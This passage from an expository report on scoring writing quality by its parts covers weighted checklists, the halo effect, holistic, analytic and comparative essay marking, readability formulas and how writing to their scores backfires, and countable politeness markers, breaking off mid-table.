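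The items also have to be on a comparable scale. Dawes divides each item by its own spread before adding, because otherwise a test score that runs to 800 would swamp a grade average that runs to 4. Unweighted sums do less well without this step, and Grove and Meehl found that sums of raw scores did worse than weighted ones. Yes-or-no items mostly avoid this problem, but an item that nearly every response meets will hardly affect the ranking, whatever its weight.

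The more important condition is that a higher score on any item must predict a better outcome, whatever the scores on the other items. Dawes calls this a conditionally monotone relationship. For example, a higher aptitude score is never a reason to expect worse grades. Regular metre, in Sibley's example, does not meet this condition, so no fixed weight would be right for an item that checked for it. A grader could instead judge whether the metre suits the poem, but that takes taste.

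### When the judgement is the standard

Most of these studies had an outcome that did not depend on the expert's opinion, such as how long Einhorn's patients lived or whether Burgess's parolees succeeded, so the researchers could show that the expert was wrong. Warmth and style have no such outcome. If readers find the office's letter to Ruth cold and a formula scores it as warm, no later event can prove the formula right.

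Goldberg could check his models against diagnoses as well as against the clinicians' ratings. The models departed from the ratings, but the diagnoses showed that most of the departures did no harm. Without the diagnoses, an Rₛ of 0.77 would show only how far the weighted sums fell short of the ratings they were meant to reproduce. When readers' ratings are the standard, every departure counts as an error in the sum, even one that corrects a careless reader.

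Some of Dawes's outcomes were themselves overall ratings, so the contrast is not absolute. The faculty ratings in his table are general impressions of graduate students. He also predicted how happy couples said they were from how often they made love minus how often they argued. Among 42 couples in Missouri, 28 of the 30 happy ones made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy ones argued more often. In a later study of 27 people in Oregon, the difference correlated 0.40 with happiness ratings on a seven-point scale. A crude sum can therefore help predict a quality that people judge as a whole. But a correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16% of the variation, and few people would accept the formula as a definition of a happy marriage.

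A panel's average rating could also serve as the outside outcome. One reader's opinion of a letter can differ from most readers', and a checklist might come closer to the panel's average than that reader does.

Dawes thinks a weighted sum is useful even when there is nothing to check it against. He imagines an admissions committee that wants students who will flourish professionally, which nobody can yet measure. The committee knows that intelligence and past work count in a student's favour, so he sees no reason to rely on intuition alone. The argument is reasonable if the committee knows which items matter and whether each counts for or against a student. It is weaker for warmth, because the usual signs of warmth do not always count in a text's favour.

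### An apology that does not add up

Even where a weighted sum predicts overall ratings well, the features may not combine by addition. Suppose a shop apologises to customers for a lost order. Some apologies admit fault, some sound sincere, and readers rate each one from 1 to 10. An apology with neither feature gets 2, one with only one feature gets 3, and one with both gets 9. All four types are equally common.

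An additive model gives each feature a fixed number of points. Apologies that admit fault average 6 and the others average 2.5, so admitting fault is worth 3.5 points, and by the same arithmetic so is sounding sincere. Here are the best additive predictions:

| Apology | Readers' rating | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 2 | 0.75 |
| Admits fault only | 3 | 4.25 |
| Sounds sincere only | 3 | 4.25 |
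| Both | 9 | 7.75 |

The mean rating is 4.25, and the ratings' squared differences from it add up to 30.75. Each prediction is off by 1.25, so the squared errors add up to 6.25. The model therefore explains 1 − 6.25/30.75, or about 80%, of the variation, which is equivalent to a correlation of 0.89. It also ranks the four apologies in the right order.

Yet the model is wrong about how the features work. It always adds 3.5 points for each, but either one adds one point on its own and six when the other is already present. Admitting fault in an insincere letter, for example, barely raises the rating. A score that gives credit only when both features are present would explain about 98% of the variation in these ratings.

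Dawes's ellipses show the same thing in real data. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the three products. The value of each feature therefore depended on the others, but an equally weighted sum of the three features still correlated 0.97 with the result. A high correlation may mean only that more of each part never makes the whole worse, so it does not show that the whole is the sum of its parts.

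The correlation also depends on which cases are in the sample. Suppose 45% of the shop's apologies have both features, 45% have neither and 10% have just one. The additive model now explains about 95% of the variation, though readers react to each kind of apology exactly as before. Its error on the one-feature apologies has grown, because it predicts 5.25 for letters that readers rate 3, but these letters are too rare to have much effect on the overall figure.

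### The halo effect

The items in the apology example describe the letters correctly, but human graders' item scores are often inaccurate because of the halo effect. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920. He found that when army officers rated men on separate traits, such as physique, intelligence and leadership, the ratings agreed with one another more closely than he thought the traits themselves could.

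Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson produced the halo effect in a 1977 experiment. Students watched one of two recorded interviews with the same lecturer, who spoke with a European accent and came across as warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version tended to find them irritating. The students did not think their liking for him had influenced these ratings.

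The halo effect can make a quality look additive when it isn't. Suppose a grader dislikes the one-feature apologies so much that she marks them as having neither feature. Her marks add up to 2 for the apology with both features and 0 for the other three. The best predictions from these totals are 9 for the first apology and 2.67 for each of the others. Her mistakes raise the share of variation explained from 80% to about 98%. A researcher who saw only her marks might conclude that two simple items add up to a good apology, when the grader had rated each apology as a whole and recorded that rating twice.

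This problem doesn't affect Goldberg's figures, because his 11 scores came from the patients' own answers to a questionnaire. It is serious when the same person scores the items and gives the overall rating, which is common when people judge writing or bedside manner. Having different people do the two jobs removes the influence of one grader's personal likes and dislikes, but not a halo that most readers share, and the students' reactions to the lecturer suggest that readers often do share one. The safest items are ones that a program can count, such as the number of words, or ones that a researcher has deliberately changed while leaving the rest of the text alone.

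## Overall marks, component marks and paired comparison in essay marking

Examiners have marked essays both as wholes and by parts for about a century. Marking by overall impression came first. In 1920 the psychologist Cyril Burt proposed marking separate criteria, mainly to make markers agree more closely, and by 1939 this method was called "analytic". The Australian education researcher Royce Sadler gives this history in a critique of the method, *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009).

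### How examiners mark

In holistic marking, the examiner reads the essay, notices whatever stands out, and forms an overall judgement before choosing a point on the scale. The examiner works out the reasons for the mark afterwards. Some examiners use short descriptions of typical work at each grade and pick the one that fits best.

In analytic marking, the examiner marks each criterion separately and then combines the marks into a total. Each criterion may have its own numbered scale and weight, or the criteria may form the rows of a grid in which each cell describes one level of one criterion.

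Sadler reports that markers usually form an overall view of an essay as they read and settle the separate marks afterwards. Reading an essay once for each criterion takes too long, and markers care first about how the essay works as a whole. He quotes a 1963 research survey that describes beginners deciding the total first and then dividing it among the categories so that the marks add up.

### How far readers disagree

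In the classic study of disagreement between readers, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), 53 distinguished readers graded 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and were left to apply their own standards. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between two readers was 0.31, so one reader's grades typically accounted for about 10% of the variation in another's.

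More than half of the variation in grades came from chance or from one reader's personal preferences. To explain the rest, the researchers used factor analysis, which looks for groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together. They found a substantial core of agreement and five "schools of thought", which stressed ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording respectively. Readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another, so sharing a profession did little to make their grades agree.

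*A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950) gives some reason for caution about the schools. Torgerson and Green analysed 20 readers and 38 essays and found one large general factor and three weak groupings, which they thought might be due to chance. The 1961 groupings are harder to dismiss because they rest on far more readers and papers.

A panel can be consistent even when its members are not. If r is the typical correlation between two readers, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average of k readers:

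reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.31, the average mark from five readers has a reliability of 0.69, compared with 0.82 for ten readers and 0.96 for all 53. A second panel of 53 similar people would therefore put the papers in nearly the same order. But a paper's average mark can differ from the marks most readers gave it. For example, a paper with original ideas and dreadful spelling may end up in the middle of the scale although hardly any reader put it there.

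The schools also suggest a reason for analytic marking. If one reader cares mostly about ideas and another about mechanics, an examiner can have each reader mark both and combine the marks using fixed weights. Diederich published an analytic scale for essays in 1966, and Haswell, in *Paul B. Diederich?*, argues that both the scale and the 1961 study deserve a fresh reading. Fixed weights don't settle which school is right, because whoever writes the scale chooses them.

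### Whether the component marks differ

Component marks add information only if they can differ from one another. Humphry and Heldsinger's *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity* (2014) found that they hardly differed in one large testing programme. About 200 trained raters in Western Australia marked stories by some 87,000 schoolchildren, giving each story an overall mark and marks for eight other criteria, such as vocabulary, punctuation and text organisation. About 55% of the children got the same mark on all nine criteria or on all but one or two. Total scores bunched around 9, 18 and 27, the totals for straight ones, twos and threes. The same children's reading and mathematics scores did not bunch in this way.

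To test whether the pattern came from the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression spreads across the criteria, the researchers had 27 raters mark 632 stories, with each rater scoring only one criterion. Nine raters marked each story without knowing the others' marks. The pattern persisted, so the halo effect could not be its main cause.

Next they looked at the wording of the criteria. One criterion gave two points to a story with a beginning and a complication, and another gave two points to a text with two or more connected ideas. A story that meets the first description almost has to meet the second. Rewriting the criteria to reduce such overlaps weakened the pattern only modestly.

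They concluded that the larger cause was that most criteria had the same number of levels. A marker might distinguish seven grades of vocabulary but only three of paragraphing, and has to invent distinctions when a grid has eight levels for each. The test designers studied about 100 sample stories and gave each criterion only as many levels as they could tell apart. The bunching had appeared in five successive years but was absent in the three years after the change.

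Humphry and Heldsinger take this as evidence that raters were now judging each criterion independently. This is plausible, and comments from the raters support it, but the smoother totals alone don't prove it. A rater could form only one overall impression and translate it into each criterion's scale. When every scale has the same steps, a slightly better impression can raise all nine marks at once. When the steps differ, it raises one or two marks at a time, so the totals spread out even though the rater has made only one judgement.

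The reliability figures also suggest that the criteria still overlapped. The index of internal consistency, which is high when the criteria rise and fall together, fell only from 0.96 to 0.94. If it is treated like Cronbach's alpha, a similar index, the average correlation between criteria fell from about 0.73 to about 0.61. Some of that overlap is real, since the children were roughly 7 to 11 years old and older children tend to do better on all the criteria. But a halo effect also pushes the index up, and the index does not measure whether two raters would agree.

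Readers can also mix their view of the writing with their view of the writer. In *Modeling student evaluations of writing and authors*, college students rated four essays containing different kinds of errors. Their marks for ideas, organisation and other traits formed a single factor with their ratings of the writer's intelligence.

### When the sum contradicts the marker

Sadler's objection would apply even if markers could judge each criterion independently. It concerns tasks with no single right answer, such as essays, designs and client interviews. Experienced markers sometimes find an essay brilliant even though it would not earn full marks, because it is not outstanding on every criterion. Other essays do well on each criterion but still seem mediocre to them.

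When the formula's total conflicts with their own judgement of an essay, some markers accept the total. Others raise or lower the component marks until the total matches the grade they think the essay deserves. Sadler says those who do this are reluctant to tell students or colleagues, because it could look like fudging. The practice also undermines research that compares analytic and holistic marking, since adjusted totals will correlate closely with holistic marks whether or not the criteria capture the quality.

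An essay may have a decisive strength that the marker can identify but that none of the published criteria covers. Rewarding it would break the implied promise to students that only the listed criteria count, but ignoring it would give the essay the wrong grade.

Sadler uses "indeterminacy" to mean that a marking system cannot reach a fully valid grade from its own parts. This differs from vagueness, which better wording might fix. Published lists for written work usually have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from such lists and could have found more. Any usable list is therefore a sample, and some essays will have important features it omits. Some qualities may also be impossible to put into words, so no list can include them.

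He proposes a strict test for a list of criteria. A list passes only if nobody can find or write an outstanding piece that doesn't excel on every criterion, or a piece that is strong on every criterion and still not good. The six-item condolence rubric fails the second part, because the office's message to Ruth is strong on all six items and still not good.

Adding component marks also lets good presentation make up for an essay that barely addresses the question, even though a marker might reasonably give such an essay no credit for presentation. It can also make markers seem to agree more than they do. With three criteria scored from 0 to 4, only one combination of marks gives the top total of 12, but 19 combinations give 6. If one marker awarded 4, 2 and 0 for argument, structure and style, and another awarded 0, 2 and 4, their totals would match but they would give the student opposite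 advice.

Sadler developed these observations in conversations with academics and doesn't estimate how often the conflicts occur, so they show that a list can fail but not that it usually does. He also acknowledges that holistic markers tire, grow more lenient or severe, let the previous essay affect the next one, and may be biased by what they know of the student. He sees little reason to think that judging each criterion separately avoids these faults. He recommends training students to judge whole pieces of work themselves and to explain their judgements afterwards.

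### The case for explicit criteria

One argument for explicit criteria is fairness. Students who know the criteria in advance can shape their work accordingly, and everyone is held to the same standards. A student who appeals can ask where her essay fell short on a particular criterion, which she can't do if all she has is a mark of 58. Feedback is also faster because the marker has already recorded strengths and weaknesses. These benefits matter even if a holistic mark would sometimes be more accurate, but they are smaller if markers choose the total first and fill in the reasons later.

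Some research also suggests that criteria help markers agree. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, conclude that rubrics can lead markers to interpret students' work in relatively similar ways, but they ask for more rigorous research on validity and reliability. Humphry and Heldsinger list a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby among the studies that found rubric judgements reliable. They also describe an experiment in which mechanical features influenced raters' marks for a piece of writing more than content did, even when the raters used a rubric.

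The choice between analytic and holistic rubrics may depend on the purpose. Drawing partly on Jonsson and Svingby, the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020) advises that analytic rubrics are often more accurate for individual students. It adds that holistic rubrics are thought to be easier and cheaper for describing whole populations.

Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, examined 27 publications critical of rubrics. They found that, with few exceptions, the evidence for the criticisms was neither direct nor strong, and that several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. They also object that many critics consider only rubrics for high-stakes or final marks. That objection is fair against any claim that rubrics usually distort grades, but it doesn't answer Sadler's point that a fixed list leaves things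 out. Sadler's point is about how such lists work, so a few clear cases are enough to support it.

More recent research has concentrated on teaching. In *Using rubrics for formative purposes*, Jonsson, Panadero and colleagues (2025) looked for factors that may affect whether rubrics succeed when teachers use them to help students learn. A rubric might well help students revise a draft even if its total score were a poor measure of the finished essay's quality.

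### Turning choices into a scale

Comparative judgement uses neither a checklist nor a scale. Judges only choose the better of two essays, and different judges compare each essay with several others. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics* summarizes Daisy Christodoulou's (2017) argument for the method, which is that absolute judgements against a rubric are unreliable. She also worries that teachers and students will reproduce the items in a rubric superficially.

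The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, turns the choices into a scale. It gives each essay a positive number, its strength. If essays A and B have strengths a and b, then

probability that a judge prefers A to B = a / (a + b)

Suppose 15 judges compare every pair among essays A, B and C. Ten prefer A to B, ten prefer B to C, and twelve prefer A to C. Strengths of 4, 2 and 1 fit these results exactly. For example, they give A a probability of 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, of beating C, which is 12 wins in 15. Real data rarely fit perfectly, so a program finds the strengths at which each essay's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Researchers usually report the logarithms of the strengths, here 1.39, 0.69 and 0, so that equal distances on the scale mean equal odds of winning.

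The judges do not have to compare every pair. If A beats B by odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, the program can work out that A should beat C by 4 to 1, even if nobody has compared them. This assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale, which is doubtful if judges fall into schools like Diederich's. Suppose instead that A has better ideas and B has better wording, and that half the judges favor ideas and half favor wording. The judges will split evenly, and the model will rate the two essays as equal although no judge thinks they are.

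The scale also has no fixed point. Doubling every strength leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the model can rank essays but cannot determine which ones pass. Examiners have to add essays with agreed grades to set a pass mark. Students get no advice on what to improve unless the judges write comments.

Humphry and Heldsinger describe a 2010 study in which 20 judges each compared about 100 pairs of writing samples. Other markers scored the samples on the redesigned rubric, and their scores correlated 0.921 with the scale produced by the comparisons, so the two shared about 85% of their variation. But the rubric was itself partly holistic, since 6 of its 42 points were for an overall judgement. A wide spread of ability would also raise the correlation, because almost any method can distinguish a beginner's story from a fluent one.

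A compromise is to compare each text with fixed samples that represent points on a scale. *Benchmark rating procedure best of both worlds* tested this on texts by upper-elementary pupils. The ratings agreed with both holistic and analytic scores but varied less between raters.

### Cost, reliability and length

The main practical objection to comparative judgement is the amount of reading. The Western Australian test had about 72,000 stories after the redesign. If each needed 20 comparisons, the judges would have to make 720,000 choices. With 200 judges, that is 3,600 choices each, and every choice means reading two stories. If each story had a single marker instead, the same 200 people would read 360 stories each. The method suits a class or a research sample better than a whole school system.

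Pooling many readers also makes it harder to tell whether paired comparison is more reliable than marking. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging 20 overall marks per essay from readers like Diederich's would give a reliability of 0.90. A fair test would give both methods the same reading time.

The usual reliability estimate for a comparison scale is the share of its variance that does not come from estimation error:

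reliability = (variance of the estimated scores − error variance) / variance of the estimated scores

Reliability estimated from one group's comparisons can be too high when a program chooses each new pair by looking at earlier results, a method called adaptive comparative judgement. If judges tossed a coin every time, an essay that won its first three comparisons would get a high score, and the program would then match it with other essays that had won by chance. Winning half of those later comparisons would seem to confirm that it belonged among the best, so the scores would stay spread out even though the choices were random. A safer check is to give the same essays to a second group of judges and correlate the two scales.

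Even two groups that agree perfectly may both be responding to length or neat presentation. The instruction to pick the better essay does not discourage this. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), lawyers recovered the intended order better by direct choice than by rubric, partly because the better documents were longer. Researchers can test for this by asking judges to compare essays of similar length. They cannot simply subtract the effect of length from the scores, because a longer essay may have earned its marks by developing an argument that a shorter one only mentions.

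## Readability formulas as an early test of scoring prose by parts

Readability formulas, which researchers have built since the 1920s, estimate how hard a text is to read from a few countable features, usually the length of its words and sentences. They are an unusually clean case of scoring prose by parts because a marker's general impression cannot influence the counts. Difficulty affects how much readers understand and how fast they read, so researchers can check the scores against those measures rather than opinion.

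### Building a formula

Researchers develop most readability formulas the same way. They collect passages, test readers to find out how hard each one is, and count features of the language. They then use regression to select the few features that best predict difficulty and assign each a weight.

*Conceptual and Empirical Bases of Readability Formulas* (Anderson and Davison, 1986) describes one of the first readability formulas. In 1928 Vogel and Washburne took 700 books that 37,000 children had said they liked, and compared each book's language with the reading-test scores of the children who had named it. Their formula used four counts, including the number of prepositions in 1,000 words and the number of words not on a list of the 10,000 most common. Its predictions correlated 0.85 with the children's average scores.

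Later formulas made do with one feature for words and one for sentences. The best known comes from Rudolf Flesch's *A new readability yardstick* (1948):

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 84.6 × (syllables / words) − 1.015 × (words / sentences)

A high score means an easy text, and the University of North Carolina gives 64 as the score for plain English. Edgar Dale and Jeanne Chall published a rival formula in the same year. It uses the share of words missing from a list of familiar words instead of a syllable count.

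Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, adapted Flesch's formula for the US Navy. They gave 531 enlisted trainees a reading test, and then passages from training manuals with every fifth word missing. Filling such gaps is called a cloze test. Each passage received the lowest school grade at which half the readers could fill at least 35% of the gaps. A regression on the grades of 18 passages gave what people now call the Flesch–Kincaid grade level:

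grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The exact weights hardly matter, as Dawes would expect. Kincaid and colleagues found that rounding the formula's three numbers to 0.4, 12 and 16 changed the grade by only about 0.1.

### A scrambled passage

Here are two sentences from an imaginary manual:

> The pump will not start if the valve is shut. Open the valve, wait ten seconds and press the button.

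They contain 20 words and 23 syllables, which makes 10 words per sentence and 1.15 syllables per word. The grade is therefore 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.15 − 15.59, or 1.88, so a second-grader should be able to follow the instructions. Here is the same passage with the words shuffled inside each sentence:

> Valve not the if start pump shut is will the. Button seconds the press open ten and valve wait the.

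None of the counts has changed, so the grade is still 1.88, though nobody could start the pump from these instructions. A less obvious case is "The valve will not start if the pump is shut", which reads smoothly but makes no sense. The formula must give all these versions the same grade, just as the six-item rubric had to give the two messages to Ruth the same score.

A cloze test would expose the scrambled version because readers could not guess the missing words. Taylor (1953), in *Cloze Procedure*, distinguished his test from "element counting" methods such as Flesch's and Dale and Chall's, which assume that the counted elements correlate closely with ease of understanding. That assumption may hold for ordinary prose, since people rarely write like the scrambled passage.

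### How well the formulas predict difficulty

Anderson and Davison report that formulas can account for 60% to 80% or more of the variation in how hard readers find different texts. The highest figures come from studies with a very wide range of texts. In 1966 John Bormuth's text features explained 80% to 85% of the variation. When Rodriguez and Hansen repeated his study in 1975 with seventh-graders and texts suited to them, the figure fell to between 20% and 40%. The lower figure matters more to a seventh-grade teacher, who chooses from a narrower range of texts.

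These figures also describe the average scores of groups of readers. Anderson and Davison guess that the best formulas would explain perhaps 10% of the variation in individual readers' scores, but nobody had done that analysis when they wrote.

In the Navy data, the new formula was off by more than three grade levels on some passages. It rated a passage about when to salute at grade 9.3, but trainees reading at grade 5.8 could understand it, presumably because they had already learned when to salute. It rated a passage about who owns the stock in military supply centres at 12.7, but trainees needed a reading level of 16.0 to understand it.

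Tests against other standards have given mixed results. *Why Readability Formulas Fail* (Bruce, Rubin and Starr, 1981) cites a 1976 review by George Klare, a leading authority on the formulas, in which 39 of 65 studies found a positive correlation with measures such as reading speed or comprehension. Only half of the studies that measured comprehension found one. The paper also describes an experiment in which 171 naval cadets rated how understandable nine sets of test instructions were. Their ratings correlated −0.65 with Flesch's scores, so the cadets tended to find the instructions harder when the formula rated them easier. Nine texts are too few to settle much, but the result is a reason not to assume that a formula will match readers' overall ratings.

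### Rewriting text to improve the score

If short words and sentences make prose easy, shortening them should help readers. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, tested this on Navy recruits with eight passages from a standard reading test. They replaced uncommon words with common ones, broke up the sentences, or did both. This had a large effect on the score:

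| Version | Words per sentence | Flesch–Kincaid grade |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.3 | 11.5 |
| Simpler words | 22.0 | 10.1 |
| Simpler sentences | 9.8 | 7.3 |
| Both | 10.2 | 5.5 |

Simplifying the passages had almost no effect on understanding. In the first experiment, 230 recruits saw the questions before reading. Simpler words raised the share of correct answers from 60.0% to 63.3%, but the weaker readers did slightly worse on the doubly simplified passages than on the originals. In the second experiment, 571 recruits read under time pressure, and simpler words raised the weakest group's score from 26.0% to 30.7%. In the third, 124 recruits took a cloze test, and the doubly simplified version raised scores by 1.5 percentage points.

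Only the fourth experiment found a gain of practical size. Its 244 recruits had to answer from memory without knowing the questions in advance, and simpler words improved the weaker readers' performance by 13%. Yet simplifying the words had lowered the reading grade least. Simplifying the sentences had lowered it far more but made no significant difference in any of the four experiments.

Duffy and U'Ren then went back to the first and fourth experiments to see whether the formula could at least be used to identify the harder passages. Among the original passages, a higher grade went with fewer correct answers, with correlations of −0.70 and −0.57. Among the doubly simplified passages, the correlations were −0.77 and −0.84. The link disappeared among the passages in which only the words had been simplified, and correlations based on eight passages are rough. Still, the formula sorted the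 passages fairly well, though it did not predict what would happen when someone changed the features it measures.

A feature can predict a quality without producing it. Duffy and U'Ren suggest that a conscientious writer uses simple words and sentences, organises the material well and gives examples. On this account, short sentences are a sign of a careful writer, but splitting up a careless writer's sentences does not organise the material. Anderson and Davison offer a similar explanation for vocabulary. A text full of unfamiliar words is usually about an unfamiliar topic, and the topic makes it hard to understand. In experiments that swapped up to a third of the content words for harder synonyms, such as "pulverize" for "grind", word difficulty accounted for an average of only 4% of the variation in comprehension.

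One objection to the Navy experiments is that their rules for simplifying were rigid. Every sentence had to be a simple one with at most two phrases, and the choppiness may have cancelled out some of the benefit. Changes made to satisfy a formula often have this fault. Bruce and colleagues give an example from a series of school readers. The original sentence explained that after a fire a tree will heal its wounds "by growing new bark over the burned part". The adapted version put a full stop after "wounds" and continued, "It will grow new bark over the burned part." This change lowers the Flesch–Kincaid grade from 8.3 to 3.3, but it also removes the word "by", so readers must work out for themselves that the new bark is how the tree heals.

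Davison and Kantor (1982) compared the original and adapted versions of four texts and found that several changes aimed at a readability score made the writing harder to understand. The adaptations worked best where the adaptor wrote conscientiously instead of aiming at a score. Davison and Kantor analysed the wording of the texts and called for experiments to find out what makes a text readable.

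Conversely, some studies found that understanding improved while the readability score stayed the same or got worse. Anderson and Davison describe a 1979 study in which Robert and Veda Charrow rewrote the instructions that judges give to juries. Shortening the words and sentences did not improve people's recall and sometimes made it worse. A second rewriting concentrated on the main ideas and on sentence structure. One definition of contributory negligence, for example, stayed 17 words long but now said that the plaintiff "actually helped cause his own injury". These revisions hardly changed the readability scores but significantly improved people's recall. In another study, Isabel Beck and colleagues revised two children's stories to clear up vague pronouns and explain unfamiliar ideas. Third-graders remembered the central events better, although the new versions scored a grade harder.

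In UXmatters' *Readability Formulas* (2019), the plain-language specialist Ginny Redish recalls revising a lease for tenants with low literacy. She and her colleagues changed the heading "Security Deposit" to "Promise Money", which every formula scored as easier because it has fewer syllables and more common words. The new heading failed when they tried it on tenants. Adults who struggle to read can still know everyday business terms, and an unfamiliar heading is hard to understand even if it is short.

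### The formulas' defenders, and their use as targets

Klare held that readability formulas predict difficulty and that writers should not write to fit them. He advised writers to look for a more familiar word, which will usually be shorter, and not just any short word. Jeanne Chall gave similar warnings, and both noted that simplifying words and sentences did not consistently improve comprehension. Klare thought simplification would help only under certain conditions, such as when readers are poorly motivated, short of time and new to the subject.

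This supports the formulas as predictors but gives less support for using them in revision, because Duffy and U'Ren followed the kind of guidelines Klare recommended and set up the conditions he thought most favourable. They accept that simplifying can help in extreme cases, where readers don't know much of the vocabulary and the sentences are very complex.

Some of the formulas' designers used them to guide writing as well as to predict difficulty. Kincaid and colleagues recommended their formulas for making Navy manuals easier, though they noted that splitting sentences in two is a fairly simple way to improve a score. Kincaid (1980), in *Development and Test of a Computer Readability Editing System (CRES)*, later described a program that flags long sentences and uncommon words for writers to change. Davison (1981), in *Readability*, thought a formula would almost inevitably influence revision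 once someone had to bring a text to a particular level.

Governments turned this pressure into formal requirements. According to Duffy and U'Ren, a 1979 survey found that two-thirds of the American states that required clear writing in consumer documents had set a formula score as the test, and military specifications increasingly did the same. The Air Force required the narrative sections of technical orders for its C-5A transport aircraft to score no higher than tenth grade. Some states would consider a series of school readers only if it met a formula's criteria.

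Formulas appealed to the Navy because it added or revised 400,000 pages of manuals a year, far too many to test on readers, and expert judges did not agree on which texts were clearest. A formula was cheap, and contractors could not dispute the result. Bruce and colleagues argue that formulas are valid only for text that is "honestly written", meaning that its author was trying to communicate and not to satisfy the formula. A legal target gives authors a reason to write for the score, much as a reward does for a model in training. The Government of Canada's *Readability formulas, programs and tools* reports that the experts who later wrote the international standard for plain language decided not to support the formulas. Their standard is based on whether readers can find, understand and use what they need.

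### Recent tests against ratings and eye movements

Newer formulas count more features, and *Assessing Readability Formulas in the Wild* (2023) reports that those features predict people's judgements of readability better than the traditional ones do. But a formula that predicts judgements may not predict how easily people read. In *Surprisal Takes It All*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 180 adults reading paragraphs from *Guardian* articles, some in the original and some simplified by an editor for people learning English. For each text, they tested whether a bigger change in a formula's score went with a bigger gain in reading ease, such as faster reading or fewer backward glances.

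The formulas were moderate to poor predictors. The best traditional formula, Coleman–Liau, which counts letters instead of syllables, beat three modern ones. Two of those three had been fitted to people's judgements of which text was easier to understand or which they had read faster, so a formula fitted to readers' opinions can predict their behaviour worse than one that counts letters. Most formulas showed no significant correlation with backward glances. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (2025) notes that researchers studying software that simplifies text have often compared automatic quality scores with human judgement but have paid less attention to how readability formulas relate to either.

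Gruteke Klein and colleagues propose a replacement called surprisal, which measures how unexpected each word is to a language model, given the words before it:

surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word in its context)

A word with a probability of one in eight has a surprisal of 3, and a text's score is the average over its words. This average matched or beat the best traditional formula on every measure of reading ease. Unlike a syllable count, it depends on word order, so the scrambled pump instructions should score much worse than the originals. But clichés are predictable too, so a writer could lower the average by using them. The texts in the study came from an editor who was trying to help learners, so the results don't show how well surprisal would work on prose written to score well on it.

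## Predicting politeness and formality from features of the text

Politeness, like warmth, can't be checked against an outside measure the way readability can against comprehension. Researchers therefore take readers' ratings as the standard and test how well they can predict the average rating from features of the wording.

### Politeness as the management of face

Most lists of such features draw on the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, whose book *Politeness* (1987) looks for the principles behind polite speech in different languages. Their central idea is face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for a person's public self-image. HEC Paris' *Supports politeness and face saving* (2023) describes positive face as the wish for other people's liking and approval, and negative face as the wish to act freely. Criticism threatens positive face, and a request threatens negative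 face.

Speakers can soften a threat to the listener's face to different degrees. Suppose Maya wants a colleague to check a report. "Check this report" does nothing to soften the request, which Brown and Levinson call bald on-record. "You're so good at spotting mistakes, could you look at this?" appeals to positive face. "I'm sorry to bother you, but would you mind checking this?" respects negative face by acknowledging the imposition. "I do hope there are no mistakes in this report" is off-record, a hint that Maya can deny having meant as a request. Duy Tan University's *politeness theory and the concept of face* says that how much softening a speaker needs depends on the social distance between the two people, their relative power, and how large an imposition the request is in their culture.

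### Twenty countable markers

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013), in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors*, turned this theory into a list that a program can check. They collected requests between Wikipedia editors and requests from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. To control for length, they had people rate only two-sentence requests that ended with a question.

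Five paid raters in the United States scored each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", imagining that a co-worker had sent it by email. The researchers put each rater's scores on a common scale and averaged the five scores for each request. The average request has a score of 0, and the standard deviation is 0.7. The scores cover 4,353 requests from Wikipedia and 6,604 from Stack Exchange.

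A program then searched the Wikipedia requests for 20 markers, using word lists and automatic grammatical analysis of each sentence. The table lists some of the markers, with the average score of the requests that contain each one.

| Marker | Example | Average politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | "I really appreciate that you've done them" | 0.87 |
| Deference | "Nice work so far on your rewrite" | 0.78 |
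| "Please" within a sentence | "Could you please say more" | 0.49 |
| "Could" or "would" | "Could/Would you" | 0.47 |
| Greeting | "Hey, I just tried to" | 0.43 |
| Apology | "Sorry to bother you" | 0.36 |
| Hedge | "I suggest we start with" | 0.14 |
| "Can" or "will" | "Can/Will you" | 0.09 |
| "Please" at the start | "Please do not remove warnings" | −0.30 |
| Appeal to fact | "In fact you did link" | −0.38 |

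These averages describe whole requests, so they don't isolate what each marker contributes. A writer who apologises may also hedge and say "could", and the politeness of that one request then counts towards the averages for all three markers.

### Accuracy against plain words and against people

The researchers next trained two programs, both support vector machines, to sort requests into polite and impolite. One was a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a request and ignores their order. The other used the same words plus the 20 markers. *Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* (2020) used the linear form of this kind of program to match earlier work on the same corpus. A linear support vector machine is a weighted checklist with a pass mark, except that its weights are learned from data.

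For the human benchmark, three new raters scored each request, and the researchers counted how often their average score fell on the same side as the original label. Random guessing would match the label 50% of the time.

| Training data and test data | Words only | Words and markers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, tested on Wikipedia | 79.8% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
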